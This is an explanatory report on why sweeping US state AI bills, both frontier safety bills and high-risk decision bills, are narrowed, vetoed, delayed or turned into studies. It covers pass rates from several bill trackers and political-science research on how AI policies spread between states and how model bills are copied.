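# Why sweeping US state AI bills are narrowed, delayed or turned into studies, and what survives

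## How a state AI bill is passed, narrowed, vetoed or turned into a study

Because Congress has passed no general law on artificial intelligence (AI), most American attempts to regulate it start in state legislatures. Legislators introduce far more AI bills than they pass. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a survey for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, tracked 210 bills from 42 states that could affect private companies in 2025, and about 9% of them became law. The broadest bills seldom become law as first written. Committees narrow them, governors veto them, legislators postpone them in later sessions, and occasionally a committee removes every duty and leaves only an order to study the subject.

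### Two families of sweeping bill

A *frontier safety bill* puts duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to address catastrophic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's official analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

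A *high-risk decision bill* regulates AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. One example is Massachusetts' H 97, which failed. According to the law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists bills in five states, H 97 would have required companies that build or use such systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination.

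The families of bills differ most in whom they cover. A high-risk decision bill may cover any bank, landlord or hospital that screens people with software. A frontier safety bill covers a handful of companies, which its drafters usually identify using two numerical thresholds.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets its threshold for models by computing power, defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the figure matches the one in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 federal order that used it to trigger reporting requirements.

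A developer counts as a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's law has the same two thresholds. In both states, every frontier developer must disclose some information, but only the large ones must write a full safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the California law.

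A company can work out both numbers from its own records, so the state doesn't need a laboratory to tell whether the law applies. But neither number measures how dangerous a model is. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more models, and better training methods may let a dangerous model stay below it. Small changes in wording can also change which models a bill covers. SB 3444, a failed bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have counted a model as frontier if it used more than 10^26 operations *or* cost more than $100 million in computing. Replacing *or* with *and* would have covered fewer models without changing any of the bill's duties.

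### From filing to the final vote

A bill begins when a member files it, though the member need not have written it. In California, an outside group can develop a bill and campaign for it as its "sponsor", as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project did for SB 53. A member can also file a placeholder, which the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* calls a "spot bill". It makes only trivial changes to a statute, so that members have something to amend after the deadline for new bills. SB 315 in Illinois appears to have started in much the same way, since its record on the bill-tracking service LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, still carries the title "BUSINESS-TECH".

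Leaders then assign the bill to a policy committee, which considers its substance. Most bills end here, usually without a vote. About 96% of New York bills never reach a committee's agenda for a vote, according to the New York State Assembly (2026). A sensitive bill may need approval from two policy committees in the same chamber.

A committee that supports a bill's subject but not its text can write a *substitute*, a complete new text under the same bill number. Virginia's House Bill 797 went through several substitutes in one month. The version that a House technology committee proposed on February 2, 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *House Bill No. 797*, 2026) would have had a state agency license *independent verification organizations*, private expert bodies that assess AI systems against a standard. Assessment would have been voluntary for companies.

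Bills that cost the state money go next to a fiscal committee, usually with a *fiscal note*, an official estimate of the cost. California's process is unusually severe. The cost threshold is $150,000 in the Assembly and between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate, depending on the fund, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. The appropriations committee generally puts any bill at or above the threshold on its *suspense file*, a holding list. Twice a year, it announces its decisions on hundreds of these bills in one rapid hearing, and any bill it holds is dead for the year. CalMatters' *How does the legislative process work?* calls the file "dreaded and mysterious", and chairs seldom give a public reason for their decisions.

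An AI bill that requires an agency to license auditors or read incident reports will often exceed such a low cost threshold. Its author therefore has a reason to cut the public supervision and keep the duties that companies carry out themselves. Fiscal committees can also redraft a bill. In Virginia, the House Appropriations Committee proposed its own substitute for HB 797 a week after the technology committee's version.

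On the floor, most bills need a simple majority, which in California means 41 of 80 Assembly members or 21 of 40 senators. The process then repeats in the other chamber (only Nebraska has a single chamber), where new committees can amend the text. Both chambers must pass identical text. If the chamber of origin rejects the other's amendments, a *conference committee* with members from each tries to write one version.

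Changes in the second chamber come late, when a sponsor may have to choose between a weaker bill and none. The Assembly amended SB 53 on September 5, 2025, about a week before that year's session ended. On February 24, a Senate committee of the Virginia General Assembly considered a text of HB 797 that replaced licensing with an instruction to a legislative commission to evaluate whether a licensing framework would be feasible. That instruction became law. The act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), set a November 1, 2026 deadline for a report, and a budget item, the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), gave the commission only $25,000 for the work.

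### Short sessions and second chances

How much a delay harms a bill depends on the legislative calendar. The table combines the dates in the National Conference of State Legislatures' (NCSL) *2026 Legislative Session Calendar* (2026) with the grouping of legislatures in its *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021).

| State | Regular session in 2026 | Type of legislature |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 5 to August 31 | Full-time |
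| New York | From January 7, through the year | Full-time |
| Illinois | From January 14, through the year | Full-time "lite" |
| Colorado | January 14 to May 13 | Hybrid |
| Connecticut | February 4 to May 6 | Hybrid |
| Virginia | January 14 to March 14 | Hybrid |
| Texas | None | Hybrid |

In 2015, full-time legislatures had an average of 1,250 staff and hybrid legislatures 469, figures that indicate the scale but not current staffing. A legislature with few staff and a two-month session probably relies more on outside groups for technical drafting and has less time to fix a bill that runs into trouble. Many states also set a *crossover deadline*, the date by which a bill must pass its first chamber.

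A bill that misses a deadline can sometimes still pass. According to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*, more than half the states run two-year sessions in which a first-year bill can *carry over* into the second year. In California, under Justia's text of the *California Constitution*, such a bill must pass its own chamber by January 31 of the second year. Illinois allows more time, and SB 315 stalled there in April 2025 and did not move for almost thirteen months. Between May 11 and May 21, 2026, its sponsor filed four floor amendments, and the Senate adopted all four and passed the bill. The House passed it on May 27 by 110 votes to none.

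### The governor and the starting date

A governor can sign a bill, veto it or, in most states, let it become law by doing nothing. In eleven states, a bill dies if the governor doesn't act on it after the session has ended, which is called a *pocket veto*. California's legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it almost never does.

A governor who signs a bill with misgivings can publish a *signing statement* that sets out objections and asks for changes. The statement does not change the law, but it gives legislators a list of changes to consider in the next session. In New York, a governor with misgivings can also negotiate a *chapter amendment*, a separate bill that the legislature agrees to pass in exchange for the governor's signature on the original. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from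 a watchdog group, gives an invented example. The legislature votes to cut a limit on campaign donations from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but wants to avoid the headlines a veto would bring, so she signs it on the promise of a later bill that sets the limit at $12,000.

Legislative leaders, the sponsors and the governor's staff negotiate these deals in private. As far as Reinvent Albany knows, the agreement has no legal force, and the original text is the law until the amendment passes. But the group had never heard of a chapter amendment that failed. New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, was amended this way. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* reports that the governor signed it on December 19, 2025 on condition that an amendment would make it nearly identical to California's. She signed the amendment on March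 27, 2026.

Even after a bill becomes law, its duties may not apply for some time. California laws normally take effect on the next January 1, and Steptoe's *Tracking Key Legislative Protocol Issues* gives 60 or 90 days as the usual wait across the states. Drafters of sweeping bills often set a longer delay. Illinois's law requires disclosure statements and protects whistleblowers from January 1, 2027, but doesn't require safety frameworks and outside audits until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives opponents another session to seek a repeal and Congress more time to displace the law with a federal one.

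### Six outcomes

A sweeping bill can end in any of six ways.

| Outcome | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted largely intact | The law keeps the bill's main coverage, duties and means of enforcement | Illinois SB 315, at least from the Senate floor onward: the House changed nothing and the governor signed it |
| Enacted narrower | The bill becomes law but loses a substantial part of these | New York's RAISE Act, after its chapter amendment |
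| Replaced by a study | A commission, task force or committee examines the question in place of the duties | Virginia HB 797 |
| Vetoed | Both chambers pass the bill and the governor rejects it | California SB 1047, a frontier safety bill of 2024 |
| Enacted, then delayed or repealed | A later act postpones or removes the law | Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the legislature postponed before its duties began |
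| Died | The bill never reaches the governor | Connecticut SB 2 in 2025 |

Connecticut's SB 2 began as a broad bill on high-risk decisions. The Senate passed a much reduced version concerned mainly with transparency, but the bill never became law, so it counts as died. A late starting date in the original bill, such as Illinois's, does not count as a later delay. When a vetoed bill comes back under a new number, as SB 1047 in effect did as SB 53, each bill has its own outcome.

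### Measuring dilution

*Dilution*, the weakening of a bill between its introduction and its operation, can happen in four dimensions. Scope is which companies, systems and harms the bill covers. Duties are what those companies must do. Penalties are what they face for a violation. Enforcement is who can act against a violation, and with what powers.

SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 in at least two of these dimensions. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's account, the later bill dropped three duties: safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. It also dropped large penalties set as a percentage of computing cost. Enforcement can shrink while the duties stay the same. New York's failed A 8884, a high-risk decision bill, would have let both the attorney general and injured individuals sue, whereas Illinois's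 SB 315 gives individuals no right to sue. The dimensions can also move in opposite directions. New York's March 2026 amendment created an oversight office for frontier developers while bringing the rest of the law closer to California's.

A bill's length is a poor guide to how much it would burden developers. A few lines making developers liable for injuries without proof of fault (strict liability) could burden a company more than a long chapter of reporting rules. New York's failed A 8833 proposed this. A longer bill can also contain a large concession to developers. Illinois's SB 3444 set out requirements for safety protocols and transparency reports, but it would have shielded a developer that published them from liability for any critical harm it had not caused intentionally or recklessly.

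## How many AI bills pass, and which kinds

Most AI bills fail, but their failure rate isn't unusual for state bills. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker from a firm that follows bills for clients, puts the average success rate for all state bills at under 15%. In 2025, MultiState counted 1,208 AI bills, of which 145 (12%) became law. In 2024, it counted 635, of which 99 (nearly 16%) became law. Some kinds of AI bill pass far more often than others, but the size of the gap is hard to measure because trackers define "AI bill" differently.

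### Definitions and pass rates

MultiState's definition covers task forces, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Gluck and colleagues counted only bills affecting private companies, and left out those that only set up a task force, updated a criminal code or supported workforce training. They also left out laws that only postpone an earlier law, so Colorado's 2025 delay of its AI Act isn't among their 20 successes. Some of the 20 had passed both chambers but still awaited a governor's decision.

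Academic researchers have made narrower counts and counts that cover more years. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) uses a tracker from the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the US States* (Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn) combines NCSL's yearly lists. It counts 142 measures as successes, including 15 that legislatures "adopted" rather than enacted, which are probably mostly resolutions.

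| Count | Period | Bills introduced | Successes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 145 | 12.0% |
| Gluck and colleagues | 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| Dawson and colleagues | 2025, to June 27 | 260 | 22 | 8.5% |
| Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn | 2019–2024 | 888 | 142 | 16.0% |

The trackers' counts of laws differ even more. For 2025, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counted 73 AI laws in 27 states. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University counted 159 in 46 states, according to its director, Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. The center had counted 121 laws by July 1, 2025, while the Brookings tracker showed 22 on June 27.

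Deepfakes probably account for some of that gap. Dawson and colleagues found that none of the 53 bills on sexual images made without consent or on child abuse material had become law by late June. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 67 laws on deepfakes of all kinds over the full year. Some of these passed after June, but most legislatures finish their sessions by July, so the Brookings tracker probably missed many laws or defined the subject more narrowly.

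Companion bills also lower the apparent passage rate. In New York and several other states, a member of each chamber often files the same bill, so two bills produce one law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) says the firm counts New York's pairs as two bills when members introduce them and as one when they become law. This understates the passage rate in New York, which usually introduces more AI bills than any other state.

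A pass rate for 2026 isn't available yet. A copy of MultiState's tracker saved by Longterm Wiki shows 1,561 AI bills in 45 states by March, already more than in all of 2025. Babwah Brennen counted 109 AI laws from 29 states by July 1, slightly fewer than a year earlier, when the laws came from 39 states. More bills and fewer laws would mean a lower pass rate, but the two organizations' counts use different definitions, so they can't be combined to calculate one. California had also not yet acted when he counted. Its legislature considered 96 AI bills in 2026 and passed fewer than half, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026).

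### Studies pass more often than rules for companies

Nazareno and Douglas-Glenn also sorted their 888 bills by NCSL's topic labels. A bill can have several labels, so the rows below overlap.

| Topic | Proposed | Approved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 169 | 36 | 21% |
| Government use | 296 | 52 | 18% |
| Responsible use (chiefly bans on discriminatory AI) | 138 | 16 | 12% |
| Private-sector use | 264 | 23 | 9% |

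A bill that NCSL labeled as a study was more than twice as likely to pass as one about companies' use of AI. But the label includes any bill that creates a "regulatory, advisory, or oversight entity", so a bill to set up a powerful AI regulator would also count as a study.

Legislators still propose many more rules for companies than studies. NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025) shows 475 bills on private-sector use and 142 on studies as of September 2025. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that NCSL's total for private-sector bills reached 589 by the end of 2025, up from 86 in 2023.

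Few of the resulting laws bind companies that build or use AI. MultiState found that 28 of the 144 AI laws in its full-year report for 2025 put specific mandates on private developers or deployers (organizations that use an AI system in their business). Another 22 put mandates only on public bodies. The firm's November analysis covered 26 of the 28 laws. Of those, 15 applied to deployers in a single field or use, such as health insurance or food delivery. MultiState classed only five as broad, and one of those only extended an older Utah law.

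Bills setting sweeping rules for deployers did worst. MultiState counted about a dozen in 2025, and no bill on algorithmic discrimination became law that year. Narrower subjects have done better since. Babwah Brennen counted more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and 14 laws in the first half of 2026. That is roughly the usual pass rate for AI bills, so chatbot bills produced many laws mainly because legislators introduced so many. A handful of states introduced frontier safety bills, and only one of those states passed one.

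### The Brookings study of 386 bills

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, examined the Brookings tracker as of October 20, 2025, when it held 386 bills from all 50 states. They grouped about 20 categories of bill into three themes: responsible governance, transparency and trust, and protection of the individual.

Responsible governance was the smallest theme, with 114 bills, but it had the most successes. Forty-four had passed (38.6%) and 64 were still active (56.1%), which leaves 6 failures (5.3%). In transparency and trust, the largest theme, 15.5% had passed and 80% were active, so about 4.5% had failed. Protection of the individual had the lowest share of bills passed and the highest share still active.

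If each bill belongs to a single theme, responsible governance had 30% of the bills but produced more than half of the laws. It produced 44 laws, while the other two themes had 272 bills and pass rates of at most 15.5%, which amounts to at most 42 laws.

These rates count every active bill as not passed. The rates are much higher among bills with a final result, at 88% for governance (44 of 50) and about 78% for transparency. That calculation overstates both pass rates, because many of the "active" bills were probably stuck in committee with no real chance of passing. According to MultiState, unfinished bills in 21 states would expire at the end of the year. The ranking of the themes is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

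The 38.6% figure also covers more than study bodies. Denford and colleagues describe governance bills as providing oversight of government operations, which includes rules for how agencies buy and use AI as well as commissions that study it. They suspect these bills pass easily because they are "standard institution-building proposals" that meet little ideological resistance. A separate student analysis of NCSL data, *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, shows how wide such a category can be. Its "public-sector governance" category covers 223 bills on buying, using and overseeing AI in government, including 46 about education and 19 about health. A law that makes police disclose their use of AI in reports would fit this category, although it imposes a duty and creates no study body.

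### Do richer states fail more often?

Denford and colleagues also asked which features of a state are associated with success or failure. They used *qualitative comparative analysis*, in which researchers score how far each case belongs to a set, such as "high-income states", and then look for combinations of conditions that recur where the outcome occurs. The method does not estimate the average effect of each condition. The six conditions here were income per person, success in reducing poverty, human capital (education and technical skills), the business environment, the governor's party and how the state usually votes.

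Because so few bills had passed or failed, the authors analyzed the *absence* of each outcome. Four combinations went with bills not passing:

- a weak business environment
- low human capital
- high income together with a Democratic-leaning electorate
- a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state

Each of three conditions was associated with bills not failing: a Democratic governor, low human capital, and success in reducing poverty combined with a Republican-leaning electorate.

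In states with less educated populations and fewer technical workers, AI bills tended to remain active rather than pass or fail. A state can have a low failure rate because its bills never reach a decision, so the article's finding that richer and better-educated states have more failed bills and higher failure rates doesn't show that poorer states are better at passing AI laws.

The authors offer two conjectures to explain these patterns. One is that bills in educated states are more ambitious and technical, which divides interest groups and attracts more scrutiny. The other is that technology companies in rich Democratic states persuade legislators to stall bills. Both are plausible, but this analysis can't show whether the failed bills were more ambitious or who opposed them, because its six conditions describe states, not bills. The histories of individual bills can test both ideas.

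The sample is also small, since the published percentages imply at most about 40 failed bills across 50 states, again assuming that the themes don't overlap. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so 50 states can't cover every combination, and a few states could determine a result. Income doesn't appear in any of the three combinations associated with bills not failing, so the claim about richer states seems to come from a simpler comparison. That claim is a reasonable lead for further research but too weak to explain why sweeping bills fail.

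### The share of bills about task forces

The widest look at study bills is *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University. They collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, using keywords such as "artificial intelligence" and "facial recognition", and removed budget bills and bills that mentioned the subject only in passing.

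They then used *topic modeling*, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. The model produced 12 topics, which they merged by hand into seven clusters. They assigned a bill to every topic for which the model gave it a probability of at least 25%, so one bill could belong to several clusters.

The "AI Task Force" cluster contained 531 bills, about 30% of the sample. It included about half of the federal bills (122 of 240) and 26% of the state bills (409 of 1,564). It was still larger in the states than the cluster on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, which contained 288 state bills and includes most broad rules for developers and deployers.

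Many task-force bills proposed a study from the start, so a large share of them doesn't mean that legislatures often turn regulation into study. Connecticut's HB 5047 of 2025, one of the researchers' examples, was titled as an act creating a task force on AI and the state workforce. The researchers analyzed only the most recent version of each bill, so they couldn't distinguish such bills from regulatory bills whose duties had been removed.

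### How often regulation becomes a study

None of these counts measures how often a regulatory bill turns into a study, but MultiState's figures give a rough upper limit for 2025. Only 27 of that year's AI laws contained no mandates, and these included laws on testing self-driving cars as well as laws creating or extending task forces. Even if all 27 had started as regulation and become studies, they would make up about 2% of the 1,208 AI bills introduced, far fewer than the number that died.

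This limit leaves out any bill that a committee turns into a study but that then fails to pass, and any study that needs no new law. Dawson and colleagues reported that 34 states were studying AI in 2025, and 10 of them had given the work to a standing committee. The share could also be much higher among sweeping bills, because there are few of them. If legislators had turned three of the dozen or so broad deployer bills of 2025 into studies, the rate for that group would have been about 25%.

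To measure this properly, researchers would start with every bill that, as introduced, put duties on private developers or deployers. They would collect each later version, including committee substitutes and the enacted text, and code each provision for scope, duties, penalties, enforcement and any required study. Two people should code each bill independently because some are hard to classify. For example, a strict definition of regulation would exclude Virginia's HB 797 because its licensing plan was voluntary.

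Software could do much of the initial search for deleted duties by comparing a bill's first version with its last, using the method Pham and colleagues used to match sentences between bills and model bills. Researchers would also have to search budgets, resolutions and other bills for studies that moved there. They should then report conversions to studies as a share of all regulatory bills, of those that a committee amended, and of those that became law in any form. The last share would probably be the highest, because it leaves out all the bills that died.

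## How AI bills spread from state to state

Legislators watch other states and often borrow text from their bills. Political scientists call it *policy diffusion* when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Similar laws don't prove diffusion, because two states may have been responding to the same problem or the same lobbyist. Much of the research on diffusion tries to tell these cases apart.

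### Four mechanisms

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguished four ways in which a policy spreads:

- *Learning*: officials adopt a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere, as if Illinois legislators waited to see whether California's incident reports revealed anything useful.
- *Competition*: officials consider how their neighbors' choices affect the local economy, as when a governor fears that an AI company will move to a state with fewer rules.
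- *Imitation*: officials copy a government they want to resemble, as a small state might copy an AI law simply because California passed it.
- *Coercion*: a higher government applies pressure, as Congress would if it withheld grants from states that regulate AI.

Scholars disagree about the list. Gilardi (2016) describes a consensus on learning, competition and emulation (another word for imitation), which leaves out coercion.

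Competition can also encourage adoption. If states gain from having the same rules, each adoption makes the next more attractive. A legislator may copy California's wording for this reason, so that developers face one set of requirements, although the result looks the same as imitation.

To separate the effects of learning, competition, imitation and coercion, Shipan and Volden studied when the 675 largest American cities adopted three kinds of smoking restriction between 1975 and 2000. They measured the chance to learn by the share of a state's population living in cities that already had the restriction. For competition, they divided the population of nearby cities without the restriction by the city's own population. A town next to an unregulated city five times its size scored 5, and a higher score meant that its restaurants could lose more customers to its neighbors. For imitation, they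 checked whether the nearest larger city had adopted the restriction, and for coercion, whether the state had passed its own law or barred local ones.

They found evidence for all four. The effect of imitation faded quickly. Larger cities were better at learning from others and less worried about losing business. The measures overlap, however, because a restriction in a neighboring city is both a lesson and an example to copy, and it also changes the competition for business.

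Smoking restrictions were also unusually easy to learn from, because researchers had studied their effects and cities rarely repealed them. Frontier safety laws have almost no such record. New York's governor insisted on a near copy of California's law in December 2025, before the California law had taken effect. She knew that California's legislature and governor had approved the text, but she couldn't have known how well it worked.

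Coercion sometimes backfires at first. Shipan and Volden cite research on North Carolina, which gave localities three months to pass smoking rules before a state law blocked new ones. They passed 89 in those months, compared with 16 in all the years before.

### The event-history model

Researchers usually test for diffusion with *event-history analysis*, which estimates the chance that a state adopts a policy in a given year if it hasn't done so already. The data have one row for each state in each year, and a state leaves the data once it adopts. A simple version of the model is:

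log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bN + cX

Here p is the probability that a state adopts this year, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of adoption. The constant a is the log-odds when the other terms are zero. N measures past adoption by neighbors. For example, it could equal 1 if a bordering state had adopted by the end of last year and 0 if none had. The coefficient b is the change in the log-odds associated with a one-unit increase in N. X represents the state's own traits, such as income or party control, and c represents the changes in the log-odds associated with them.

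Suppose a state with no adopting neighbor has a 5% chance of acting this year, or odds of 1 to 19. If b is 0.7, an adopting neighbor roughly doubles the odds to 2 to 19, which raises the chance to about 9.5%.

A positive b doesn't prove that the neighbor caused the adoption. Neighboring states often have similar economies and voters, and the traits in X never capture all of that similarity.

### From neighbors to parties

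*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) applied a model of this kind to 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. Most came from a public database of more than 700 policies, and the rest from economics papers.

Instead of a simple N, they used a score from −1 to +1 for whether similar states had adopted a policy more often than chance would predict. For example, if 16 states have a policy and 5 of a state's 15 nearest neighbors are among them, about as many as expected by chance, the score is 0.01. If 10 of the 15 are, the score is 0.998. They calculated these scores for four kinds of similarity.

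The last column of the table converts the estimates for the 2010s into probabilities. It shows the chance of adoption when a score rises from 0 to 1 in a state that would otherwise have a 5% chance, roughly the recent average.

| Kind of similarity | Earlier coefficient | Coefficient in the 2010s | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 | 7.4% |
| Population and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 | 6.0% |
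| Presidential vote | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 | 7.8% |
| Party control of state government | Inconsistent before 2000 | 0.64 | 9.1% |

From 1950 to 2000, proximity was the best predictor of where a policy would go next. Party control has since overtaken it, though geography matters about as much as it did. The estimate of 0.64 applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. Among states with divided governments, adoption by other divided states did not predict whether a state would adopt a policy.

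When DellaVigna and Kim added measures of voters' policy views and of migration between states, the estimate for party control hardly changed. This suggests that like-minded voters in states run by the same party explain little of the pattern. They also found that, in the last two decades, states that moved from divided to single-party government became more likely to pass laws associated with the governing party, but not bipartisan ones. In earlier decades the switch made no detectable difference.

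They then simulated the spread of an imaginary policy starting in California. Under the patterns of the 1990s, it spread mainly through the West. Under those of the 2010s, it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. The frontier safety laws fit the newer pattern so far, though three states are too few to confirm it. California, New York and Illinois are far apart, and Democrats controlled all three governments when they acted.

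Policies now spread faster, but the share that reach more than 20 states within ten years hasn't grown. An AI bill that becomes associated with one party may therefore pass quickly in the states that party controls but not spread beyond them.

The data record only whether a state had the policy, so a strict law and a weak copy of it count the same. Researchers have to compare the texts to find out what changed between them.

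### Copying and legislative staff

Later adopters often change a policy they take from an earlier one, which political scientists call *reinvention*. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, measured its opposite, copying, in nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They used *cosine similarity*, a method for detecting plagiarism. A program counts how often each word occurs in two texts and calculates:

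similarity = sum of (Aᵢ × Bᵢ) / (√(sum of Aᵢ²) × √(sum of Bᵢ²))

Aᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in the first text, and Bᵢ is the number of times it occurs in the second. The result ranges from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

The invented clauses "Developers shall publish safety reports" and "Developers may publish safety reports" share four words, each used once, so the top of the fraction is 4. Each clause has five words, so the bottom is √5 × √5, or 5. The similarity is 4/5, or 0.80.

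The example also shows a weakness of the method, because replacing "shall" with "may" removes the duty but leaves the score high. A program that discarded both verbs as common words would rate the clauses identical. Word order doesn't affect the score either. Among the real bills, Oklahoma's 2011 "stand your ground" law scored 0.88 against Florida's, even though Oklahoma had extended the right to use deadly force to people at work.

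Cosine similarity is therefore better at detecting borrowing than at measuring dilution, and Hansen and colleagues used it to detect borrowing. They compared each new law with every earlier state's version and kept the highest similarity score. They then used a two-stage statistical model to analyze first whether a state adopted the policy and then how much text it copied.

Less professional legislatures, those with fewer staff, shorter sessions and lower pay, copied more. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model predicted a copying score about 21 points lower for California, which had the most professional legislature, than for New Hampshire, which had the least. The gap was 14 points with a different index of professionalism. Spending on staff seemed to matter most, but that result was not statistically significant in a more cautious version of the model.

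When nobody has time to check copied text, mistakes can spread with it. In 2014, Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute. Legislators had copied the mistake from a *model bill*, a draft that an outside group writes for use in many states.

If the same pattern holds for AI, a state with a short session would keep more of another state's wording than New York or Illinois would. But a lack of staff can't explain why New York made its frontier law so similar to California's.

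### Whether later laws are broader or narrower

Political scientists disagree about whether reinvention expands or weakens policies as they spread. Glick and Hays, in a 1991 article on living-will laws, argued that policies become more comprehensive because later legislators learn from early versions and add to them. Mooney and Lee (1995), in *Legislating Morality in the American States*, made a similar argument based on abortion law reform between 1966 and 1972. Clark had argued the opposite in 1985, that later states adopt weaker versions because the first states to act are the ones most willing to change the status quo.

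Both processes could affect the same policy, since later legislators may learn from other states' experience what to add, while the remaining states may be less willing to regulate. Which effect is larger would depend on the policy and on how many states have already acted. Hansen and colleagues found that copying increased with time and with each further adoption, which suggests that states eventually settle on common wording. That wording could be broad or narrow, so the finding doesn't resolve the dispute.

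Breadth is also hard to measure. Mooney and Lee ranked abortion laws on a *Guttman scale*, in which a law at one level normally includes everything at the levels below it. A scale for frontier safety laws might run from disclosure to a written safety framework to an outside audit. It could not rank a law that added audits but weakened penalties, because that law would be broader in one respect and narrower in another.

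The frontier AI laws offer some evidence for each theory. New York cut back its law after passing it, and Illinois added audits to requirements like California's. Too few states have passed such laws to favor either theory.

Reinvention and dilution also differ in what a law is compared with: an earlier state's law for reinvention, and the bill as its sponsor introduced it for dilution. If a sponsor proposes audits and strict liability and the legislature passes only the audits, the bill has lost a major duty, but the law is still broader than California's.

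### The first test on AI laws

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is an early event-history analysis of AI laws. It uses NCSL's list of 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which were enacted. One version of the model drops a state after its first AI law, and another allows repeated adoptions.

Neither version showed a significant effect from adoption in a bordering state. Adoption by an ideologically similar state made no significant difference either, and the same was true when the researchers examined introduced bills instead of enacted ones. States were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. States under single-party Democratic control were more likely to pass them, but this result was significant only at the loose 10% level.

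The lack of a neighbor effect is only weak evidence against diffusion, because the analysis covered just 27 laws. The researchers tested about 15 possible influences at once, which leaves fewer than two laws for each. As a rough rule, statisticians often recommend around ten events per variable. The version that counted only each state's first law had even fewer events. Having a neighbor with an AI law could have doubled a state's odds of adoption without the effect reaching statistical significance. Few states had such a neighbor for most of the period.

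The broad definition of an AI law also makes any influence between neighboring states harder to detect. The bills included Colorado limits on government use of facial recognition and a Utah program to promote AI projects between universities and companies. A state might closely copy its neighbor's facial recognition law but have no reason to copy its economic development program. Treating both as "AI policy" would obscure any influence either one had.

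The economic findings need similar caution because the inflation rate was national, so every state had the same figure in a given year. That leaves only a handful of different inflation rates in the data, and anything else that changed nationally in those years could produce the same pattern.

Researchers could run a better test using the far larger number of bills since 2022. They could follow one kind of bill at a time, such as high-risk decision bills, and record which duties each state adopted.

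### Model bills and the legislators' group

Text comparison can detect borrowing even in bills that never pass. Pham and colleagues compared their 1,804 state and federal bills with three model bills. Workday, a human resources software company, reportedly wrote and promoted one. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, published another in December 2023. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organization that supplies drafts to state legislators, completed its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024.

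The researchers divided each text into sentences and scored the similarity of sentences by how few insertions and deletions would turn one into another. Unlike cosine similarity, this method accounts for word order. They called a bill "highly similar" if at least ten sentences of the model bill had a match of 80% or better.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the similar bills appeared |
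|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress and four states |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | States only |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | States only |

The three model texts had 25 matches in total, or about 1.4% of the 1,804 bills if no bill matched two of them, so direct copying from these texts was rare. The share must have been higher among broad bills on automated decisions, because most of the bills dealt with other subjects.

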